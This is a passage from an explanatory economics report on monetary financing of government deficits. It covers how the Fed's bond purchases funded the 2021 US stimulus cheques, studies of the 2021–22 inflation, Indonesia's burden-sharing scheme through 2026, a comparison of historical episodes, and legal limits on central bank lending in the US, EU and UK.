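If a pension fund bought the Treasury bond that financed one adult's $1,400 payment in March 2021, the fund's bank deducted $1,400 from the fund's deposit and sent the same amount of reserves to the Treasury's account at the Fed. The payment then moved the reserves to the household's bank and added $1,400 to the household's deposit. When the Fed later bought the bond from the fund with new reserves, the fund got its deposit back. The table treats the banks as one.

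| | After the Treasury borrows and pays | After the Fed buys the bond |
|---|---|---|
| Household | Deposit up by $1,400 | Deposit up by $1,400 |
| Pension fund | Bond up by $1,400, deposit down by $1,400 | No change from the start |
| Commercial banks | No change in total deposits or reserves | Reserves and deposits both up by $1,400 |
| Fed | No change | Owns a bond of $1,400, owes reserves of $1,400 |
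| Treasury | Owes $1,400 to the pension fund | Owes $1,400 to the Fed |

The first column contains no new money, because the household has gained what the pension fund gave up. The Fed's purchase creates the extra $1,400.

The Fed now owed the banks $1,400 in reserves, on which it paid 0.1 percent in March 2021, or $1.40 a year. By the end of July 2023 it was paying 5.4 percent, or $75.60 a year. The Fed had never promised to leave the money in circulation, so financing the cheque this way was closer to cheap short-term borrowing than to monetisation, though a household with an extra $1,400 in its account had little reason to care about the difference.

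### Prices from 2020 to June 2022

The first round of cheques had little visible effect on prices. Shops, restaurants and airports were closed or empty, and in April 2020 households saved about a third of their income after tax. Inflation rose sharply in the spring of 2021, as the economy reopened and the third and largest round arrived. It reached 7 percent in December 2021 and peaked at 9.1 percent in June 2022, the highest rate in more than forty years.

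The quantity equation, applied to the period from the end of 2019 to the middle of 2022, gives roughly these changes:

| | Change |
|---|---|
| Broad money (M2) | +42% |
| Velocity | −17% |
| Real output | +4% |
| Prices across the whole economy | +13% |

If velocity had stayed constant, that much extra money would have raised prices by about 37 percent, but people held on to a large part of it.

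Across the whole economy, lost output accounts for little of the price rise. With growth of 2 percent a year, output would have risen about 5 percent instead of 4, so about 1 percent of GDP was missing. Prices were about 8 points above where 2 percent inflation would have taken them. But these figures don't show shortages of particular goods. Households that couldn't go on holiday all bought cars, furniture and electronics at the same time, just as carmakers ran out of chips.

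### Whether supply, spending or money caused the inflation

The best-known study of the American inflation is *What caused the U.S. pandemic-era inflation?* (2023), by Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF. They recall that the earlier debate over the spending laws was about the labour market. Optimists thought that low unemployment would barely affect inflation and that people would go on expecting stable prices. Pessimists feared that such large packages would overheat the labour market and push up wages, and that people would then expect inflation to last.

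Bernanke and Blanchard tested this with a small model of wages, prices, and short-run and long-run inflation expectations. The model estimates how each normally responds to the others and to outside factors such as energy prices, food prices, shortages and job vacancies per unemployed worker. They could then remove one factor at a time and see how much inflation remained.

Bernanke and Blanchard attribute most of the surge in US inflation to what they call shocks to prices given wages, meaning that firms raised prices by more than their wage costs could explain. Energy is the clearest case. Oil rose from less than $70 a barrel in late summer 2021 to more than $100 for most of March to July 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to NBER's *Unpacking the Causes of Pandemic-Era Inflation in the US*. The labour market contributed little at first, though there were about two vacancies per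 unemployed worker in early 2022, compared with 1.2 before the pandemic. But a tight labour market has a longer-lasting effect on inflation, so Bernanke and Blanchard concluded that the Fed could control inflation only by bringing the demand for workers back into line with supply.

The cheques may still have contributed to inflation despite this result. Suppose a family spends its $1,400 cheque on a used car, and dealers raise prices because they have few cars left. The model counts the increase as a price shock, even though the family's spending helped cause it. Blanchard and Bernanke attribute the jump in commodity prices partly to strong aggregate demand, and the price spikes in particular industries to demand running into limited supply. The model can distinguish price rises that started in the goods market from those that started with wages, but it can't estimate what inflation would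 have been without the three laws, or how much of a shortage came from lost production and how much from extra customers.

Robert Barro and Francesco Bianchi compared countries to look for the effect of government spending on inflation. They start from the fiscal theory of the price level, in which government debt is worth only as much as the future budget surpluses that will repay it. If a government spends more and nobody expects it to raise taxes or cut spending later, prices must rise to reduce the real value of its debt.

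*Fiscal Influences on Inflation in OECD Countries, 2020-2023* (Barro and Bianchi, 2023) divides the increase in each government's spending in 2020 and 2021, as a share of GDP, by the country's debt ratio and by the duration of the debt, which is roughly the average time until repayment. The division matters because a government with few bonds outstanding needs more inflation to take the same amount from bondholders. The paper's slides put average spending at 36.0 percent of GDP in 2019, 41.4 percent in 2020 and 39.1 percent in 2021, an extra 8.5 percent of GDP over two years. If inflation has to cover 80 percent of that, and debt equal to a year's GDP has a duration of five years, inflation must exceed what lenders expected by about 1.4 percentage points a year for five years. If the debt is half as large, the excess must be 2.7 points a year.

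Inflation covered an estimated 80 percent of the financing in the 37 countries studied, and present or future taxes and spending cuts covered only 20 percent. In the first version of the paper, which counted spending up to 2022, inflation's share was 40 to 50 percent, so the estimate depends heavily on the method.

Barro and Bianchi found almost no relation between their spending measure and how far a country's economy shrank in 2020, so a deep recession doesn't explain why the big spenders had more inflation. They also removed shocks that hit every country equally, but could not remove those that hit some countries harder, such as the loss of Russian gas. They had only 21 cases because they treated the euro area as one economy. Their method counts cheques, wage subsidies and hospital bills alike, and it doesn't account for whether a central bank bought the bonds, though under their theory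 this should matter little.

The third possible explanation is money growth. Claudio Borio, Boris Hofmann and Egon Zakrajšek compared it with inflation across countries in *Does money growth help explain the recent inflation surge?* (2023). The two moved one-to-one where inflation was high but were almost unrelated where it was low. Money growth jumped before inflation did, and countries where it jumped more had markedly higher inflation afterwards. Forecasters would have made smaller errors if they had taken money growth into account.

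*Money growth and the post-pandemic inflation surge* repeated the exercise a year later. Once it excluded countries with very high inflation, the link across countries was no longer statistically significant. Even the original link is weak evidence about causes, because the deficits and bond purchases that created deposits also raised spending. The results suggest that rapid money growth is a useful warning of inflation, but they don't separate the effect of the money from the effects of the spending it paid for or the closures that led governments to spend.

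Events after June 2022 don't settle the dispute. Inflation fell to 3 percent within a year while unemployment stayed below 4 percent, which fits an explanation based on fading supply shocks. But the money supply shrank by almost 4 percent over roughly the same year, which fits a monetary explanation. The euro area sent out no comparable cheques and its inflation still peaked at 10.6 percent in October 2022, so energy must have mattered a great deal there. In the United States, inflation had already reached 7 percent two months before the invasion of Ukraine. The spending laws probably caused a sizeable part of that. Of the three rounds of cheques, the third is the most likely to have added to inflation, because it arrived when much of the economy had recovered.

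### Indonesia's burden-sharing

Indonesia's trouble in 2020 began when foreign investors sold its government bonds. They took about $9 billion out of rupiah bonds, and their share of the government's debt fell from 50 to 45 percent in the first half of the year, according to *Indonesia Selected Issues* (Cerutti, Harada and colleagues, 2021). Domestic banks bought more than the foreigners sold, and the government also issued $10.9 billion of dollar bonds. It could still borrow, but interest rates had jumped and its deficit was growing.

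An emergency law let the central bank, Bank Indonesia, buy bonds directly from the government until the end of 2022. In July 2020 the two agreed on a scheme they called burden-sharing, under which the Bank would finance Rp574.4 trillion, or 64 percent, of the year's extra borrowing. Gulf Times' *Bank Indonesia agrees to buy govt debt to fund budget* lists three parts:

| Purpose | Amount, trillions of rupiah | Who paid the interest |
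|---|---|---|
| Health care, food and social assistance | 397.56 | The Bank, which returned all of it to the government |
| Small and medium firms | 123.46 | Shared |
| Larger firms | 53.37 | Shared |

The total was 3.7 percent of GDP. In August 2021 the government and the Bank agreed on further direct purchases of Rp215 trillion for 2021 and Rp224 trillion for 2022, a little over 1 percent of GDP each year.

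The interest on the first part was 4.25 percent, so the government saved about Rp17 trillion a year, or 0.1 percent of GDP. The public sector as a whole gained only if the Bank paid less on the new reserves than investors would have charged.

*Indonesia* (2020), a paper by the Dutch bank ING, predicted that the deal was unlikely to raise inflation, and for the next two years it was right. Inflation was 1.7 percent at the end of 2020, below the central bank's target, according to the IMF (2021). It peaked at about 6 percent in September 2022, after the government raised the price of subsidised fuel.

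Indonesia's method was closer to textbook money printing than the Fed's, so the difference in method can't explain Indonesia's lower inflation. The smaller size of its spending is a better explanation. The government's 2020 pandemic programme cost Rp695 trillion, or 4.5 percent of GDP, about a fifth of the American packages as a share of GDP. Output shrank by 2.1 percent that year and bank lending fell, so banks had new reserves but few borrowers. Fuel subsidies also shielded Indonesian consumers from world energy prices.

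### The limits and the exit

Critics in 2020 worried more that the government would come to depend on central bank financing than that prices would rise that year. Stephen Grenville of Australia's Lowy Institute said that large planned deficits showed the scheme was not a "one-off operation", and that politicians believed in "the myth of cheap budget financing", according to The Jakarta Post's *Experts urge BI to have exit strategy from burden sharing scheme* (2020). Some members of parliament wanted to make the scheme permanent. According to another article in the newspaper, *BI needs exit strategy in burden sharing* (2020), the Bank already owned Rp447 trillion of bonds bought in the two markets and would struggle to sell them in a small domestic market.

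In December 2022 the finance minister, Sri Mulyani Indrawati, said the arrangement would end that year, on schedule, because the crisis was over. The Jakarta Post's *Crisis over, govt pledges burden sharing with BI ends this year* (2022) also reports that a new financial law let the Bank resume direct purchases in a future crisis. The IMF (2022) had urged Indonesia to end such purchases. The Bank stopped buying new bonds from the government but did not have to sell those it already held.

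### The revival of 2025 and the rupiah

On 4 September 2025 the finance ministry and the Bank announced a new form of burden-sharing, this time without a crisis, for President Prabowo Subianto's public housing and village cooperative programmes. According to Bank Indonesia's *Fiscal and Monetary Policy Synergy to Support The Implementation of Government Programs* (2025), they would split the programmes' interest costs equally, after deducting what the government earned by placing the money in banks. The Bank would pay its half as extra interest on the government's account. By its spokesman's figures, each side would pay about 2.15 percent of the amount borrowed each year.

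The agreement didn't include direct purchases of long-term bonds. But the Bank had bought Rp200 trillion of government securities in the first eight months of the year, Rp150 trillion of it in the market or through debt swaps. It had also let the stock of interest-bearing notes it sells to absorb money shrink from Rp923 trillion to Rp715 trillion. Both steps put money into the banking system. An economist quoted in The Jakarta Post's *BI continues burden sharing scheme* (2025) questioned the legal basis for using a crisis measure in normal times.

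The new finance minister, Purbaya Yudhi Sadewa, soon backed away from the scheme, though the agreement still formally existed. He said in late October that he would not use it because it blurred the line between fiscal and monetary policy, as Investortrust's *Purbaya Rules Out VAT Cut and Ends ‘Burden Sharing’ Scheme* (2025) reports.

Investors kept worrying. Moody's and Fitch, two credit rating agencies, lowered their outlooks for Indonesia to negative in February and March 2026. By June, foreigners' holdings of Indonesian bonds were near their lowest in two decades. The Jakarta Post's *BI, Finance Ministry agree to boost asset yields to aid rupiah* (2026) reports that the Bank then promised to pay the government more on its cash, to help with its interest bill. The agreement Purbaya had disowned used much the same method.

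The same article shows how little the Bank could now gain by creating money. It was paying 7.25 percent on its own one-year notes, while the government's ten-year bonds yielded 6.9 percent. If the Bank bought Rp100 trillion of those bonds and sold notes to absorb the money, it would lose about Rp350 billion a year, so ordinary borrowing was cheaper. The Bank told investors in June that it would stop buying bonds of ten years or longer, according to The Business Times' *Indonesia’s central bank governor touts higher bond yields in investor pitch* (2026).

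Political pressure on Bank Indonesia grew over the summer. Parliament approved changes to the financial law that revived fears for the Bank's independence, and its governor, Perry Warjiyo, resigned suddenly in July. Ghifari's *Rating agencies flag credibility risks over Perry's resignation* (2026) reports that Fitch saw a risk that investors would doubt the Bank's independence. In September the Bank kept its rate at 5.75 percent although the Fed had just raised its own. The Jakarta Post's *Everything but the rate* (2026) links that decision to the Bank's wider mandate to support growth and jobs.

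The rupiah fell from about 16,400 to the dollar in September 2025 to a record low of 18,437 on 3 December 2026, losing 11 percent of its value. Burden-sharing can explain at most part of that. The rupiah's worst falls came months after Purbaya had shelved the scheme, and The Straits Times' *Indonesia’s rupiah hits record low as energy costs spike* (2026) gives other causes, including oil prices, tighter export controls, doubts about the stock market's transparency and the prospect of higher American interest rates. In November the vice president resigned and a police wiretapping scandal broke.

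Inflation has hardly reacted so far. According to Winarto (2026), in *Indonesia Central Bank Hikes Rates to Support Rupiah*, it was 3.23 percent in October 2026, inside the Bank's target range, and the economy grew by 5.47 percent over the year to the third quarter. The Bank credits fuel subsidies with containing inflation. The 2026 subsidy budget assumed about 16,500 rupiah to the dollar, so at December's rate each imported barrel costs the government about 12 percent more than planned, before counting any rise in the dollar price of oil.

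The Bank has raised its rate by 1.25 points since May 2026, to 6 percent. Its new governor, Destry Damayanti, said its measures had helped to attract $14.1 billion of foreign capital between June and November, according to Xinhua's *Indonesian government monitors rupiah slide as currency breaches 18,400 per dollar* (2026). Foreign investors will still lend to Indonesia, but at higher interest rates. On 4 December the Bank was selling dollars to support the rupiah and, according to AsiaOne's *Indonesia central bank remains in the market to stabilise rupiah* (2026), was still buying government bonds in the market. Selling dollars takes rupiah out of the banking system and buying bonds puts them back, so the purchases may serve mainly to keep banks supplied with cash. They also hold down the government's borrowing costs, so investors cannot easily tell which purpose comes first.

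## What separates the inflationary episodes from the others

Prices rose by a few percent a year in some of the seven historical episodes and by thousands of percent a month in Germany in 1923. Japan's first episode and the pandemic each have two rows in the table because outcomes within each differed so much.

| Episode | Trigger | Legal route | New money | Output | Interest rates | Inflation | How it ended |
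|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1862–96 | Banks wouldn't buy bonds at face value | Congress let the Treasury issue notes | About a fifth of war costs | War, then fast growth | 4.4–5.5% on federal bonds in the war | 25% in 1863, then decades of falling prices | Limit on notes, gold from 1879 |
| Germany, 1919–23 | Investors stopped renewing treasury bills | Reichsbank bought the bills | Nearly all government spending by October 1923 | Down by over a third per person in 1923 | 5% at the Reichsbank until mid-1922 | 29,500% in October 1923 | New currency, cap on lending, balanced budget |
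| Japan, 1932–36 | Bank syndicate had stopped buying | Direct purchases | 90% of purchases resold by the end of 1935 | Growth of 2–10% a year | About 4% on bonds | Mild | Officers killed the finance minister |
| Japan, 1937–49 | War, then rebuilding | Direct purchases | Bank's bond holdings up twentyfold in 1946–47 | Half the pre-war peak in 1946 | Held down by the state | Prices up 4.6-fold in 1946 | Balanced budget, fixed exchange rate |
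| United States, 1942–51 | Cheap war borrowing | Promise to buy at fixed prices | About a tenth of new war debt | War boom | ⅜–2½% | 14½% in 1947 | Accord of 1951 |
| Argentina since 1975 | Lenders left repeatedly | Central bank loans | About 70% of each extra peso of primary deficit before 1990 | Recession in most crises | 133% on central bank notes in 2023 | 197% in July 1989, 211% in 2023 | Currency law of 1991, which failed in 2001; no loans since late 2023 |
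| Japan since 1999 | Deflation | Market purchases | Base up almost fivefold, 2012–21 | Slow growth | About zero until 2024 | Under 1% a year to 2021, then 2.9% | Yield cap ended in 2024 |
| United States, 2020–22 | Pandemic | Market purchases | Equal to 56% of new federal debt | Slump, quick recovery | Near zero until 2022 | Peak of 9.1% | Higher rates, shrinking money supply |
| Indonesia, 2020–22 | Foreigners sold bonds | Direct purchases | 3.7% of GDP in 2020 | Down 2.1% in 2020 | 4.25% on the largest part | Peak of about 6% | Purchases ended on schedule |

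### Five possible reasons for the switch

A government might print money because lenders refuse to lend, because it can't raise taxes, or because its central bank has to obey it. It might also do so because the public will hold the money, or because falling prices or zero interest rates make printing look free. The next table lists the episodes from lowest inflation to highest and shows which of these reasons applied.

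| Episode | Lenders refused or asked too much | Taxes out of reach | Central bank had to obey | Public held the money | Deflation or zero rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan since 1999 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japan, 1932–36 | Partly | Not tried | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia, 2020–22 | Partly | Not tried | Partly | Yes | No |
| United States, 2020–22 | No | Not tried | No | Partly | Yes |
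| United States, 1942–51 | No | No | Yes | Until controls ended | Nearly |
| United States, 1862–65 | Partly | At first | No central bank | Partly | No |
| Japan, 1945–49 | Yes | Until 1949 | Yes | No | No |
| Argentina in its crises | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | No |
| Germany, 1922–23 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Governments can use a great deal of central bank money without losing their lenders. Japan after 1999 and the United States in both of its later episodes could have sold their bonds to the public, though at higher yields. When a government does lose its lenders, the central bank no longer decides how much money to create. The Bank of Japan chose how many bonds to buy in order to raise inflation, while the Reichsbank in 1923 supplied whatever the government couldn't borrow.

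Access to lenders can depend on the central bank. If investors fear a default, they demand higher yields, which worsen the budget and make default more likely. Agur, Capelle and colleagues explain in the IMF study *Monetary Finance* (2022) that a central bank can stop such a run by promising to buy the bonds with new money, provided the debt is in its own currency. The European Central Bank (ECB) made such a promise in 2012, and yields fell in the countries under pressure. Investors have to believe that the central bank would accept the resulting inflation, which could exceed 10 percent for a long time in one model the study cites. Argentina owed much of its debt in dollars, so its central bank couldn't make the same promise.

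Governments in the inflationary episodes could usually have raised taxes but lacked the political support to do so. Japan balanced its budget in 1949 once the occupation authorities insisted. German revenue recovered within two months, partly because prices had stopped rising. But adequate taxes don't guarantee low inflation. The United States had high inflation in 1947 despite a budget surplus.

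If a central bank has to obey the government, the size of the deficit largely determines how much money it creates. This helps explain why nine years of obedience did far less damage in the United States than two years did in Germany. Legal independence is a poor guide to whether a central bank will obey, since the Reichsbank became independent three months before the hyperinflation began.

How much a given amount of money raises prices depends on whether people will hold it. After 2012 Japan's banks kept most of their new reserves, and prices barely rose. Germans in 1922 and 1923 got rid of marks so quickly that prices rose several times as much as the supply of notes. Price controls can make people hold money for a while, but Americans spent theirs as soon as the controls ended in 1946.

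Deflation and zero interest rates occur only in the milder episodes. When rates are near zero, printing money saves the government little compared with short-term borrowing, and the choice between them matters only once rates need to rise. Takahashi's bond purchases began after a deflation, but within a few years they were helping to pay for a war. Falling prices can explain why a government begins to rely on its central bank, but whether it stops depends on who has the power to refuse further financing.

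### Evidence from larger samples

Several of the five conditions usually occurred together, so seven episodes are too few to separate their effects. *Modern Hyper- and High Inflations* (Fischer, Sahay and Végh, 2002) covers 133 countries, close to a fifth of which had experienced inflation above 100 percent a year. In the high-inflation countries, bigger deficits went with more revenue from money creation, in both the short and the long run.

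In *Monetary Regimes and Inflation*, the economist Bernholz surveyed thirty hyperinflations and blamed huge budget deficits for all of them. Antipa, writing for the French central bank, likewise sees lasting deficits as the usual trigger. Bernholz concluded from twelve cases that governments can't sustain deficits of 40 percent or more of their spending.

We can't learn from a sample of hyperinflations how many governments ran such deficits without hyperinflation. The United States avoided it after borrowing about 48 cents of every dollar it spent in fiscal 2020 and 41 cents the next year, though inflation peaked at 9.1 percent. That doesn't contradict Bernholz, because those deficits soon shrank and private investors still wanted the bonds. High inflation also enlarges the deficit, so a deficit above his threshold can be partly a result of inflation. In fiscal 2026 the US deficit was about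 27 percent of spending. It would reach 40 percent if receipts fell by about 18 percent and spending stayed the same.

Agur and colleagues followed inflation for ten years after each increase in the monetary base, using yearly data from the 1950s to 2020 for up to 157 countries. They didn't select countries by how badly things went, and they controlled for the previous decade's inflation, money growth and output growth.

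| Increase in the monetary base | Circumstances | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Average | Inflation up 1.5 points that year and the next; prices 6% higher after ten years |
| 1% | Average | Prices 0.3% higher after ten years |
| 100% | Average | Prices 94% higher after ten years |
| 10% | Inflation already at 2% | Inflation up by at most 0.9 points |
| 10% | Inflation already at 100% | Inflation up by 9 points |
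| 10% | Deficit below 3% of GDP | No statistically significant effect |
| 10% | Deficit above 3% of GDP | Significant and lasting rise in inflation |

Inflation also rose three times as much where the law gave the central bank little independence as where it gave a lot. These differences remained when the economists left out years of inflation above 100 percent, and the weak effect at low inflation remained when they left out QE in rich countries.

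The averages don't fit the United States after 2007, when the monetary base more than doubled with little inflation. At the time, the country was in the favourable groups because the Fed was independent and inflation was low. Its deficit is now about 6 percent of GDP, close to the average of the study's high-deficit group, and inflation is no longer near 2 percent.

Independent central banks decide for themselves when to create money, and usually do so when inflation is low. The reassuring estimate for these banks therefore describes money they chose to create. It would not apply if a government forced a central bank to pay for Musk's cheques, because the bank would no longer be independent.

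Agur and colleagues also looked at 2020, when central banks in 49 countries announced 79 emergency programmes. Fifteen included direct financing of the government. The Bank of Ghana, for example, bought a ten-year government bond that required no payments for two years. Inflation forecasts hardly moved after the announcements, whether or not the programme financed the government directly. But half the programmes were smaller than 2 percent of GDP, and people could see that they were a response to an exceptional shock. The stable forecasts are also weak reassurance because few forecasters expected the inflation of the next two years.

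### Why there is so little evidence from booms

Many governments turned to their central banks for money when output was collapsing or had recently collapsed. In Japan and Hungary, for example, output had roughly halved after the Second World War. In a boom, tax receipts rise and lenders are easy to find, so governments seldom need to create money.

The collapse in output could make money creation look more dangerous than it would be in a boom. The shortage of goods accounts for little of the danger. If output halves while money and velocity stay the same, prices only double, whereas Hungarian prices rose by an average of 19,800 percent a month. The collapse did more harm by shrinking tax revenue and frightening lenders, which left the government with a deficit that only new money could cover. A boom would raise tax revenue and reassure lenders, and growing output would absorb some of any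 new money.

The closest historical cases are imperfect comparisons. Japan's output grew by 10 percent in 1933 while the Bank of Japan bought most of the new government bonds, and inflation stayed mild. But the country was recovering from a slump, and the Bank resold most of what it bought. In the United States after the Civil War, output grew for decades while prices fell, and Congress voted for more paper money in 1874. But the pressure came from debtors, and the Treasury had a surplus.

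Musk's argument depends on new money raising prices less when output is growing fast. Agur and colleagues allow for output growth in their estimates, but they don't test for this effect.

An AI boom could also bring rapid growth and a large deficit, if income moved from wages to lightly taxed profits. None of the seven episodes combined rapid growth, falling prices and a large deficit, so they provide no direct evidence of how a government would behave in that position.

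### Legal limits in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

American law lets the Fed buy Treasury securities of any maturity "but only in the open market" (Federal Reserve, *Section 14. Open-Market Operations*). Congress added that condition in 1935. Garbade (2014), in *Direct Purchases of U.S. Treasury Securities by Federal Reserve Banks*, found no clear explanation for it. Marriner Eccles, the Fed's chairman at the time, later said that its supporters had hoped a market test would restrain deficits. Garbade calls that idea fallacious, because the Fed could still buy the same securities from investors.

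In 1942 Congress again let the Fed buy debt directly from the Treasury, provided it held no more than $5 billion of it at any one time. Eccles had wanted the Fed to be able to take whole bond issues and resell them when the market was calmer, much as Takahashi had planned in Japan. The Treasury instead used this power mostly as an overdraft for a few days around tax dates. In 1977 and 1979 it also borrowed about $2.5 billion each time because it was about to reach the legal limit on federal debt. Ron Paul, a congressman from Texas, objected that the Treasury was using a war power to make "end runs around Congress". Congress restricted the power to emergencies in 1979 and let it expire in 1981.

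The remaining ban on buying new debt directly from the Treasury restricts how the Fed buys debt more than how much it buys. Through market purchases, the Fed capped bond yields from 1942 to 1951 and bought more than half of the new federal debt in 2020 and 2021. It can also exchange its maturing bonds for new ones directly with the Treasury, as the newsletter article *Does restricting Treasury purchases to the open market matter* discusses. These exchanges create no new money, but they spare the Treasury from finding another lender. Congress could end the ban with an ordinary law, as it did in 1942.

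European law is stricter. The EU treaty's *Article 123* (EUR-Lex, 2016) forbids the ECB and national central banks from giving governments overdrafts or any other credit, or buying debt directly from them. It exempts publicly owned banks, which could in principle borrow from the central bank and buy government bonds.

In 2015 the ECB began buying government bonds from investors, and its purchases had reached €1.5 trillion by May 2017. A group of Germans argued that this was an indirect form of monetary financing. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, disagreed (*The ECB's PSPP programme for the purchase of government bonds*, 2018). It reasoned that investors could not be sure the ECB would buy any particular bond, so they weren't acting as its intermediaries. The ECB also limited how much of each government's debt it could own, and governments could not count on the purchases continuing.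 In 2020 the ECB set the ownership limits aside for its pandemic purchases, and lawyers debated whether those still met the court's conditions.

Changing Article 123 would need the agreement of all 27 member states. But the court accepted the ECB's bond purchases because the ECB was trying to bring inflation back up to just under 2 percent when there was a risk of deflation. If AI pushed prices down, the ECB would have the same justification for buying government bonds on a large scale without a treaty change.

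The British government has an overdraft at the Bank of England, the Ways and Means facility. The balance is normally about £0.4 billion and reached £19.9 billion in 2008, according to the Bank of England (2020). In April 2020 the Treasury and the Bank agreed to extend it, and The Independent reported that the government could now in effect borrow unlimited amounts. Both institutions said the government would repay any drawings before the end of the year and fund its pandemic response by selling bonds. The British barrier is the easiest of the three to change, because the Treasury and the Bank could lift the limit by agreement.

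Agur and colleagues describe how a similar arrangement failed in Suriname. The central bank lent the government 11.6 percent of GDP in 2015, and inflation rose from 3.9 percent in 2014 to 52.4 percent in 2016. The finance ministry then signed a memorandum with the central bank prohibiting such loans, and inflation returned to single digits. The government revoked the memorandum in early 2019, while its deficit was growing from 6 to 21 percent of GDP. By July 2020 the central bank had lent the government another 15.9 percent of GDP, and prices rose by 61 percent that year.
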